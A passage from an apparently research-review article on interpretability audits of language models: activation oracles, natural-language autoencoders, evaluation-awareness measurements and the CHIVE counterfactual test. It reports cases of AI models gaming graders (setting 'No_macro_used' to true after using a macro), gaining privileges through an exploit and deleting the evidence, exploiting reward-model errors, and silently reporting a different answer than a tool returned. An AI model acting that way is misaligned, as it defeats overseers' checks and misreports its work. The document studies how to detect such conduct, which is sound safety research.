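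This could be a serious problem for natural behaviours. In most planted tests, researchers train the oracle on the original model and then apply it to a version with something added, so the oracle can't have learned to ignore the addition. A natural habit is already in the model when oracle training begins. If it leaves a trace in most activations and no training answer mentions it, the oracle might learn to leave it out of its answers, and tests on planted behaviours wouldn't reveal this. It isn't clear how common such blind spots are, because Bersia and Gaintseva tested only five planted words in one small model and added activations in the middle of the oracle instead of near its start. A habit that appears only in certain situations would probably be less affected, because its trace would be absent from most training examples.

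## Natural-language autoencoders and questions with no known answer

Introspection adapters and activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits their training data. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) can be trained without them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the first model's reward. This works on any text, so training needs no planted behaviour. The new transfer question is whether a model that learns to write descriptions useful for rebuilding activations also gets better at explaining them.

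### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted at a placeholder, and writes four or five short passages about what the activation represents. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

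$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is a description sampled from the verbaliser $V$, and $R$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of this distance as its reward. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

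$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that always output the average activation $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Unmodified copies of the target produce nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tuned both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus a text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text ends. The verbaliser therefore starts out imitating Opus's guesses about another model's processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close in style to these summaries.

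### What a good reconstruction shows

A high score means that the description gives the reconstructor enough information to recover much of the activation, but the description may still be unreadable or false. In some early runs without the summaries, the verbaliser gradually began producing garbled text while its score kept rising. The verbaliser could also score well by quoting the target's input, because the reconstructor could process the same words and arrive at a similar activation.

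Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for both problems. They tested whether the finished NLAs used a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the descriptions seem to carry information mainly through their ordinary meaning. The verbalisers sometimes quoted the input word for word, but most of what they wrote was not quotation.

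It is harder to establish whether the descriptions are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a postman can find "the house opposite the bakery" without knowing who lives there. They contrast NLAs, whose reward doesn't test what an activation does, with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not represented the state, the swap would probably have failed.

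NLA descriptions often contain false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than specific details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which suggests that the reward slightly favours true claims. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

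These checks cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. Claims about the model's thinking have no such reference, so the post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls a description of a baking recipe as a text about dogs "implausible" rather than "false". Such a description is unlikely to reflect the network's computation accurately, but nobody can rule out that it does.

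Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well reconstruction tracks usefulness. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and scored them on checkable questions. Some required inferring facts from ordinary writing, such as a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of these questions, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text. Nobody had planted this knowledge in the model, so the result is good evidence that an NLA can reveal information that a model has but doesn't readily report.

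All the scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the scores fell for naming the period of a book and for naming a plausible method that Qwen had used on a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training gradually replaces information an auditor would want with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

Their test of a causal question went less well. They showed Qwen a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the square had influenced it. To find out whether it had, they removed the square and ran the question again. Scores on this test didn't improve after the first 100 steps, and none of the changes they made to the NLA raised them.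 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also used marked options in an earlier test, but they asked only whether the mark indicated the correct answer, which is a fact about the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

NLA training transfers to other ways of reading activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned Opus 4.6 verbalisers to answer questions about activations, and the verbalisers did better than a copy of Opus with no earlier practice at reading them. However, verbalisers with more NLA training weren't always better, and practice at reproducing the preceding text often worked about as well and used fewer resources.

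### Finding a hidden objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on the model from Anthropic's first auditing game, which had learned to exploit errors in reward models. The human teams that won that game had used the model's training data. The researchers trained the NLA only on generic text and gave it to an investigator agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent discovered the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

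In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found this described as a known reward-model bias in the NLA output. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviours to their common cause, which had never appeared in the introspection adapters' output. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found.

Two choices in the experiment probably made this easier. First, the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned individual behaviours but not reward models, and an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have had no reason to prefer the earlier layer. Second, the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the reward-model errors and might have added some of that knowledge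 to its descriptions. This would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence that the audited model was representing the errors while it wrote the recipe.

### Four cases that nobody planted

The paper's case studies concern odd or interesting behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, and two come from Anthropic's audit of the model before release. The evidence for the proposed causes varies considerably.

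Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found similar early references in four other conversations, each with a different language. They therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Anthropic describes this data as the cause, which is likely because the researchers predicted a rather specific mistake before finding it. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test and would show whether the examples account for all of the language switching.

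In another case, a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much different features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus read the problem, and it contributed more to the answer than the feature for 92 from the tool's result. This is fairly strong evidence that the answer came from Opus's own calculation. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that Opus had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.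 That interpretation seems to rest on the NLA alone.

For the rhyming case, the researchers gave Opus the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, a house and cheese, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the results to the target's activation at the line break:

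$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

With a large enough strength $\alpha$, Opus stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The change worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Altering the activation at the line break can therefore change the rhyme. But a vector built from a text about mice could make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a rhyme.

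To address this problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus for an odd number in another experiment, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered with the difference, odd answers became more common. The edit changed only how the description presented the reward, so it couldn't have worked simply by adding the right answer. Šekrst and Geld respond that the model could be reacting to the vector as it would to a new instruction. If so, the experiment would show that the activation affects the choice, but not that it represents a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

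In the remaining case, which the researchers call answer thrashing, Opus repeatedly gave a wrong answer to a maths problem, such as 48, although its own calculations kept arriving at 24. The researchers already suspected before using the NLA that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers attached. Descriptions that mention 48 early would fit memorisation, but they would also fit other reasons for favouring 48. The training data provides stronger evidence, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA helped them trace the behaviour to its origin there. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the model having memorised this problem with an incorrect label.

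### Silent awareness in system cards

The system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, describe using interpretability tools on questions that no experiment can fully settle. These include whether a model silently recognized that it was being tested, reasoned about its grader, or had negative emotions it didn't express. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

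For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers measured and suppressed internal signs of evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger over training. They also became active when the model read emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, which suggests that some of its good behaviour came from suspicion. But steering can have other effects. In AuditBench, it made models confess to things they hadn't done. Suppressing unrelated features for comparison can help rule out such effects.

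Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model was instructed not to use macros, but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA described this as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about misleading one. Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar case in which an early version of the model gained extra privileges through an exploit and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. In both cases, an auditor could have suspected the motive from the actions alone.

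According to a summary on a vendor's blog (Digital Applied, 2026), the card for Mythos 5 reports that about 24% of training episodes showed awareness of being graded in coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader, and that the model almost never mentioned it. Without a known answer for each episode, a figure like this depends heavily on how the researchers turn the tool's output into a yes or no.

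For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of each reply and flagged the conversation if a grading model found evaluation awareness in any of them. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on a popular coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive coding and less than 1% on real conversations. Because any one of the 50 descriptions can trigger a flag, small grading errors add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, it would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations. The method can also miss cases. In a blackmail test, Opus openly mentioned being tested in more replies than the method flagged.

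The researchers had no way to check individual verdicts, so they varied how test-like the situation was. The measured rate rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. They conclude that the measure is useful for comparing situations but doesn't give the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

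Šekrst and Geld object that the measure would change in the same way if the activations represented only the artificial style of the prompt or the format of a benchmark. Some descriptions that counted as evidence of awareness support this objection. One reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which shows that the NLA detected the format, but not that Opus had concluded it was being tested. Even if Opus had, the conclusion might not have affected its behaviour.

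### Guessing the causes without the tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for generating hypotheses, which researchers can check by other methods. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the NLA paper, tested whether an NLA was needed to come up with the causes in that paper's four case studies. They described each behaviour without giving the cause and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, ten times each, for their five best hypotheses. Opus 4.8 then identified the first hypothesis, if any, that matched the reported cause. The table gives the number of matches out of ten.

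| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in the wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreporting a tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

In every case, the models named the reported cause within three guesses in at least 60% of samples, so these case studies are weak evidence that an NLA gives auditors ideas they wouldn't otherwise have. Karvonen and colleagues add that an auditor who uses a tool to look for evaluation awareness or reasoning about rewards already has a hypothesis, which the tool can only support or weaken.

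The test probably makes guessing look somewhat easier than it is. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which could have influenced the details they included. Researchers also tend to publish cases with clear explanations, and those may be the easiest to guess. Opus 4.1 and 4.5 couldn't have learned the answers from the NLA paper, because their training data ended before it appeared. But other Anthropic researchers published the finding about rhymes in 2025, so the models may have known it.

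Naming the right cause also isn't the same as knowing that it is right. In the language case, someone with a list of five hypotheses would still have to decide which to investigate first. An NLA could help with that, and the guessing test doesn't measure how much. As an invented example, suppose that five hypotheses each start with a probability of 20%. If the NLA's output is four times as likely under the correct hypothesis as under each of the others, the correct one rises to 50%:

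$$\frac{4}{4+1+1+1+1} = 0.5$$

If the output is equally likely under all five, the probability stays at 20%, however convincing the text sounds. Early references to Russian favour the idea that Opus had formed a mistaken view of the user over the idea that it slipped into Russian at the last moment. But they are much weaker evidence on whether that view came from badly paired training examples or from some other part of its training.

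Karvonen and colleagues see choosing between hypotheses as the skill to improve, but they accept that a tool for generating hypotheses is valuable in other work, such as scanning many transcripts for anything unusual or working out what someone has planted in a model.

In the NLA paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that auditors often begin with ideas too vague to turn into precise questions. They find it hard to imagine what they could have asked an activation oracle to learn that Opus was treating the user as Russian so early. This is a good argument for NLAs over oracles, but the guessing test compares NLAs with asking a language model about the behaviour, which also requires no precise question about the activations. They also argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's answer to a question about Russian, because the question itself suggests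 an answer. This amounts to arguing that NLAs help people choose between hypotheses, which is plausible. But when Karvonen and colleagues tested whether NLAs helped a model predict the effects of prompt edits, they found no uplift.

None of the NLA paper's authors seems to have published a direct reply to the guessing test. Mossing, one of those authors, comes closest in later work with Bazzani. They cite the lack of uplift and suggest that NLA descriptions may already include everything the activations contain about how the model would behave under a different prompt. If so, a better NLA wouldn't help auditors much in choosing between causes, and they would need evidence from elsewhere, such as rerunning the model on an edited prompt.

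## Interpretability tools tested on behaviours nobody planted

Rerunning a model on edited prompts can show what a behaviour depends on, and the results can be used to test interpretability tools. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues ran such a test on natural behaviour. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and works out by experiment which parts of the prompt drive it. Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders had each helped in at least some auditing games, but none of them made it easier to predict the results of these experiments.

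### From an odd reply to a tested cause

CHIVE begins by sampling replies. For the evaluation, the target model answered 4,714 prompts 30 times each. About nine in ten of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and most of the rest involved tools. In one of them, a user wanted Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script that contained this function:

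```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get an integer from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies, for example 2 to 9 for this call.

In the screening step, Claude Opus 4.6 reads all the replies to a prompt and rates how unexpected the behaviour is on a scale of 1 to 5. The pipeline investigates behaviours that score at least 3 and appear in at least 30% of replies. For each one, Opus writes a yes/no question that a reader could answer from a single reply. Here the question is whether the reply treats `max` as the top of the function's range. The question stays the same throughout the investigation, so every experiment measures the same thing.

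Screening took the researchers more manual effort than any other step. A written rubric alone produced dull and repetitive results, so they reviewed the flagged prompts by hand and revised the instructions and examples many times. The researchers therefore influenced which behaviours entered the test, even though nobody planted them.

An Opus agent then investigates. It edits the prompt, samples 30 new replies, and has another model apply the fixed question to each of them. In the evaluation runs it does this roughly 10 to 15 times per behaviour, trying to rule out rival explanations as well as confirm the likely one. These are some of its experiments on the misread function:

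| Edit to the prompt | Replies that misstate the range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17% |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs in the function | 43% |

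Replacing both names reduces the number of replies with the error from 26 to 1. Replacing either name alone removes most of the errors, so the mistake depends mainly on the two names appearing together. The rest of the script makes little difference, and even a comment explaining the arithmetic barely helps. Gemma apparently treats anything with a `min` and a `max` as returning values between them.

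In the last step, a judge model checks whether the experiments support the written explanation. It looks for edits that changed more than intended, and for a yes/no question that doesn't capture the behaviour. The pipeline keeps an investigation for the evaluation only if five such judgements average at least 8 out of 10. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations, which cost about $2 each to run, supplied the claims for the next stage.

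### Turning the experiments into an answer key

Karvonen and colleagues don't use the written explanations as an answer key. They take up to four experiments from each investigation and turn each into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. If $p_0$ is the measured rate on the original prompt and $p_1$ is the rate after the edit, the label is:

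$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } |p_1-p_0|\ge 0.50\\ \text{false} & \text{if } |p_1-p_0|\le 0.15\end{cases}$$

They discard everything in between. With 30 replies per measurement, chance alone can easily move a rate by 10 points, but the wide gap makes wrong labels unlikely. Renaming both parameters moved the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Showing the function on its own moved it by about 7, so a claim about that edit would be false. False claims like this are fairly hard to dismiss, because the investigator thought each one worth testing. A language model that hasn't seen the result writes the description of the edit, so the wording can't reveal the answer.

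Some measured changes would still make poor questions because no explanation would help anyone predict them. For instance, the hero of a generated story might change from Sarah to Anna after any small edit. The researchers therefore used language models to filter out claims whose supposed cause was vague, claims whose result didn't recur when another agent implemented the same edit from scratch, and claims whose edit changed several things at once. They also balanced true and false claims when they applied the first filter. For Gemma, these steps reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

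The filters favour behaviours with a single clear cause, which are probably the ones where people need the least help. Removing all the filters lowered scores by a few points overall but didn't change the main result.

### What the predictor could see

The test measures uplift, which is how much a tool improves a predictor agent's judgements. In the baseline condition, the agent (Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments) reads the transcript and one claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. In the other conditions, it can also call one tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, it chooses a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about the activations there. With an NLA, it chooses up to 32 tokens per call and gets a written description of the activation at each one. With a sparse autoencoder, it gets the labels of the 15 most active features at each token it chooses.

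The predictor may only read activations. If it could edit the prompt, it could run the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. Changing the model's activations would come close to that, because the predictor could, for example, weaken the model's representation of the word "max" and see whether the error disappeared. The rule therefore excludes steering and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

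### No uplift

The table gives each predictor's AUROC on the 1,294 Gemma claims.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. The tools made only a tiny difference to the scores of Opus and GPT-5.5, but Gemini did much worse with the NLA and noticeably worse with the sparse autoencoder. Gemini may have given the tools' output more weight than the other two did. Because the result was replicated with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, it is unlikely to come from using Opus models both to investigate the behaviours and to make the predictions.

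Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to get better results from the tools, but none produced any uplift over the transcript alone. They gave Opus 2 or 10 calls instead of 5, and 16 or 64 tokens per call instead of 32. The difference in AUROC from the transcript alone stayed between -0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, in case it had been choosing the wrong ones. They also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on improving the prompts and settings for each tool.

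The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, even when the researchers trained extra activation oracles for it. The researchers then ran the pipeline on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, so the predictor could read the model's chain of thought. The score from the transcript alone rose to 0.87, and the tools still added nothing. When the researchers kept only the claims the predictor had been unsure about after reading the transcript, the transcript-only score fell to 0.78. That left more room for improvement, but no tool raised the score.

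### What the tools' output contained

The predictor did use the tools, and their output sometimes changed its answer. To find out why this didn't improve its score, the researchers looked mainly at the NLA, because its descriptions are easy to read and don't depend on how well an agent phrases its questions. They took 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour and had a language model search the NLA's output for an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. The model found one for 3 claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token in the transcript raised this only to 1.2%. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see those in the transcript and still had to guess whether they were connected.

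Weaker clues were common. A second judge, which didn't know the labels, found at least one description supporting the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Ranking claims by how often such clues appeared gave an AUROC of 0.60, so the clues contained some information about which claims were true. But adding them to the transcript reader's predictions improved the reader's score by only 0.001, which suggests that nearly all of this information was already in the text. Karvonen and colleagues treat these analyses as exploratory, and the analyses rely on language-model judges.

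One of the NLA's successes involves a user who asked for the best small model to build a chatbot. Gemma recommended MiniLM, which turns sentences into numerical representations and can't generate text. The proposed edit added a requirement that the chatbot respond to questions in natural language. That might have reminded Gemma of the problem, and the predictor gave the claim a probability of 0.50 when it had only the transcript. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't, so the predictor concluded that Gemma wasn't representing it and lowered its estimate to 0.25. It was right to do so, because Gemma kept recommending models that can't generate text.

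In another case the NLA's output misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". The user hadn't named a channel. "xqc" appeared only once in the prompt, as the default value for a different tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The predictor had noticed the default in the transcript and gave this claim a probability of 0.56. But the NLA's output described Gemma as generating examples of famous streamers. This sounded convincing because xqc is a famous streamer, and the predictor lowered its estimate to 0.32.

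The tools can also fail by leaving out the cause. Asked to write an introduction for a tabloid headline about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected", Gemma wrote about his secret charity work. Replacing "crew" with "fans" stopped this. The NLA's description of the word "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor treated the word as irrelevant and lowered its estimate from 0.34 to 0.20. It had made the same inference about MiniLM, where it happened to be right. The NLA's descriptions almost never include a causal connection even when one exists, so the absence of one is very weak evidence that an edit won't matter.

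This mistake seems to have been common. When the NLA changed the predictor's yes/no answer, the change was towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time, whether or not the edit had an effect. Accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. The other two tools shifted answers the same way, but less strongly. Such a shift mostly lowers the probabilities given to true and false claims alike, so the tools could change many answers while hardly affecting Opus's AUROC.

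A reader commenting on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the work, asked whether the tools' bigger problem was suggesting wrong causes or missing the right ones. The shift towards "no effect" can't show which, because both problems can produce it. The NLA suggested a wrong cause for "xqc" and missed the right one for "crew", and in both cases the predictor became more confident that the edit wouldn't matter.

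Later research does show that wrong suggestions are common. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the published NLA for Gemma-3-27B, the target model in the main experiment. The source text contradicted or didn't support 76.3% of the claims in the NLA's descriptions. The descriptions still contained a lot of real information, since a judge could use them to pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 98.2% of the time. In new NLAs trained on three other models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. However, a claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the model, for instance if it describes what the model expects to come next.

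Training may also do little to correct a description that names the wrong cause. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA's description can be matched to its activation among 40 candidates with 95% accuracy. But the score used for this matching couldn't distinguish a true description from a fluent one containing a single false claim. If that is right, a description that names the wrong cause could get nearly the same reward as a correct one.

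### Planted quirks and causes in the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with auditing games to where the evidence is. A model with a planted secret often represents something unrelated to the conversation. To find a secret word, an auditor can read which concepts are active just before the model replies and pick out any that don't appear in the prompt. Natural behaviours usually don't leave this kind of clue. A pair of names in the code causes Gemma's mistake about the function, so it isn't surprising or informative that Gemma's activations represent a minimum and a maximum. The auditor would need to know how the names affected the answer.

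This fits what model diffing has found about narrow fine-tuning, which often leaves a constant trace of its subject even on unrelated text. It also explains why a tool can reveal a lot about an activation and still not help with this test. But this is an interpretation of the null result that the experiment didn't test directly. The test also differed from an auditing game in two ways. The behaviours were natural instead of planted, and the question was whether a given edit would matter, not what the model was hiding. Either difference could have removed the uplift.

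Running CHIVE on models with planted behaviours could separate the two explanations. For a model that brings up submarines in military discussions, one claim to test might be "replacing the navy with a railway company would stop the remarks". If the tools helped on such claims, the planting would probably explain most of the contrast. If they didn't, the kind of question would be a more likely explanation, and success in auditing games would be a poor guide to how well a tool can identify causes within a prompt.

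Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions helped with facts about ordinary writing, but further NLA training didn't help with whether a marked option had swayed an answer. This is indirect evidence that the kind of question matters. The marking was planted, but it was also part of the prompt, so the result fits Karvonen and colleagues' account equally well.

But a tool can also disappoint on natural behaviour when the question isn't about an edit, as the activation oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* did at detecting misbehaviour. That comparison was between the oracle and a reader of the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the oracle would have helped the reader do better.

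### Causes the test can't reach

CHIVE can find only causes that someone can remove by editing a prompt. It can show that the names `max` and `min` trigger Gemma's mistake, but not which training examples led Gemma to associate those names with a range. The NLA helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trace Opus's Russian replies to its training data, but a tool that helps in this way could still fail a test based on prompt edits. Karvonen and colleagues also limit the word "explanation" to claims about behaviour that an experiment can check. A tool that correctly described how Gemma computes its answer would get no credit unless the description helped predict the effect of an edit.

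The best achievable score is also unknown, and 0.81 could be close to it. Two models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on claims like these scored slightly higher than Opus on the unfiltered ones, so Opus's score is not the limit there. But those models learned from tens of thousands of examples, so their success doesn't show that the activations contain anything more for a tool to read.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) compares monitors trained on the activations that produced a behaviour with monitors trained on activations from other runs that resemble the original. Most of the performance didn't require the original activations, but they gave a modest, consistent advantage. The advantage could be larger when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour. CHIVE's filters remove many behaviours that depend on exact wording, so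 they may remove some of the cases where activations are most useful. This filtering can't fully explain the tools' failure, because they also failed on the unfiltered claims.

The ban on interventions excludes methods that may be the most suitable for causal questions. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) show how such a method can work. They gave two small models descriptions of ethical disputes, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a search of 500 of its replies found only 113 that acknowledged it. The other model's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, and it acknowledged the suggestion in as few as 4 of 500 replies.

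To find where the suggestion had its effect, the researchers kept each reply fixed and trained a small network to make the target model's next-token probabilities match those under the other prompt by editing activations halfway through the model. The edits with the greatest effect were mostly at the question itself and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, where a person reading the reply wouldn't think to look. The researchers then patched activations at those places in the original model and found that they carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence.

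Im and colleagues also tried training the edits to reproduce the other prompt's activations, which is closer to an NLA's objective. This matched the activations better but the behaviour much less well. For one model, this training recovered 20.4% of the difference in next-token probabilities, compared with 47.8% when they trained on the probabilities. An edit can therefore reproduce an activation fairly accurately without preserving what matters for behaviour. Im and colleagues already knew the cause, because they had put the suggestion in the prompt, and their method needs both versions of the prompt. The method can show how a known cause works inside a model, but the rules of CHIVE's test would not allow it.

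### Why use a test that nobody needs to pass

Anyone who can run Gemma can find out what renaming two parameters does, so a tool that predicts the result has no direct use. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this lack of direct use is largely unavoidable, because nobody can measure how reliable a tool is on the questions where people most need it. Their test is a proxy for those questions. Success would be some reason to trust a tool on them, and failure is a bad sign.

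How bad a sign this is depends on whether the uncheckable cases are also harder for the tools, and they may not be. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes or unusual choices in a story, while system cards tend to discuss more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent deception more distinctly than confusion about parameter names, so a tool could do better on deception, the case that matters more. One point in favour of CHIVE as a proxy is that many of its edits work by changing how the model interprets its input, which a tool for reading activations should be able to detect. The NLA did so for the misread function when it described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause.

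Another objection is that system cards mostly use the tools to support claims about what a model believed, such as that it thought its workaround for a permission check was legitimate. These claims aren't explicitly about what would have happened otherwise, but Karvonen and colleagues reply that they usually imply something about that. The claim about the permission check is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the workaround illegitimate. Researchers also often take these readings after the model has acted, when its activations might represent a deception that has already happened rather than an intention to deceive. The reply is convincing, and it means evidence about beliefs can't fully replace evidence about causes.

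Samuel Marks, who supervised the research, makes a more favourable case for the tools in a comment on the forum post. He calls the test fair and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools' usefulness and reliability, but he expected them to be most valuable where studying inputs and outputs can't work well even in principle. For example, a model might avoid seriously harming someone only because it recognises a test, and it is very hard to build a realistic test that offers the chance to kill a person. Or a model might knowingly give answers whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice. CHIVE's questions, by contrast, are designed to be answerable by rerunning the model.

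Marks still thought the tools could have helped, because it isn't always obvious which feature of a prompt drives the model's behaviour. For example, one prompt asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought cited the show's popularity, but the show's position in the list mattered most. The model picked it in all 30 replies when it came first and in only 4 of 30 when it came last. A tool might have revealed that "first in the list" was unusually prominent in the model's activations. The reader who asked about misleading causes suggested that there may be little to find, since the model could have just learned that lists tend to start with the best item. The model must still represent the position in some form, because moving the show changed its choice, but that representation could be too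 weak or too spread out for current tools to detect.

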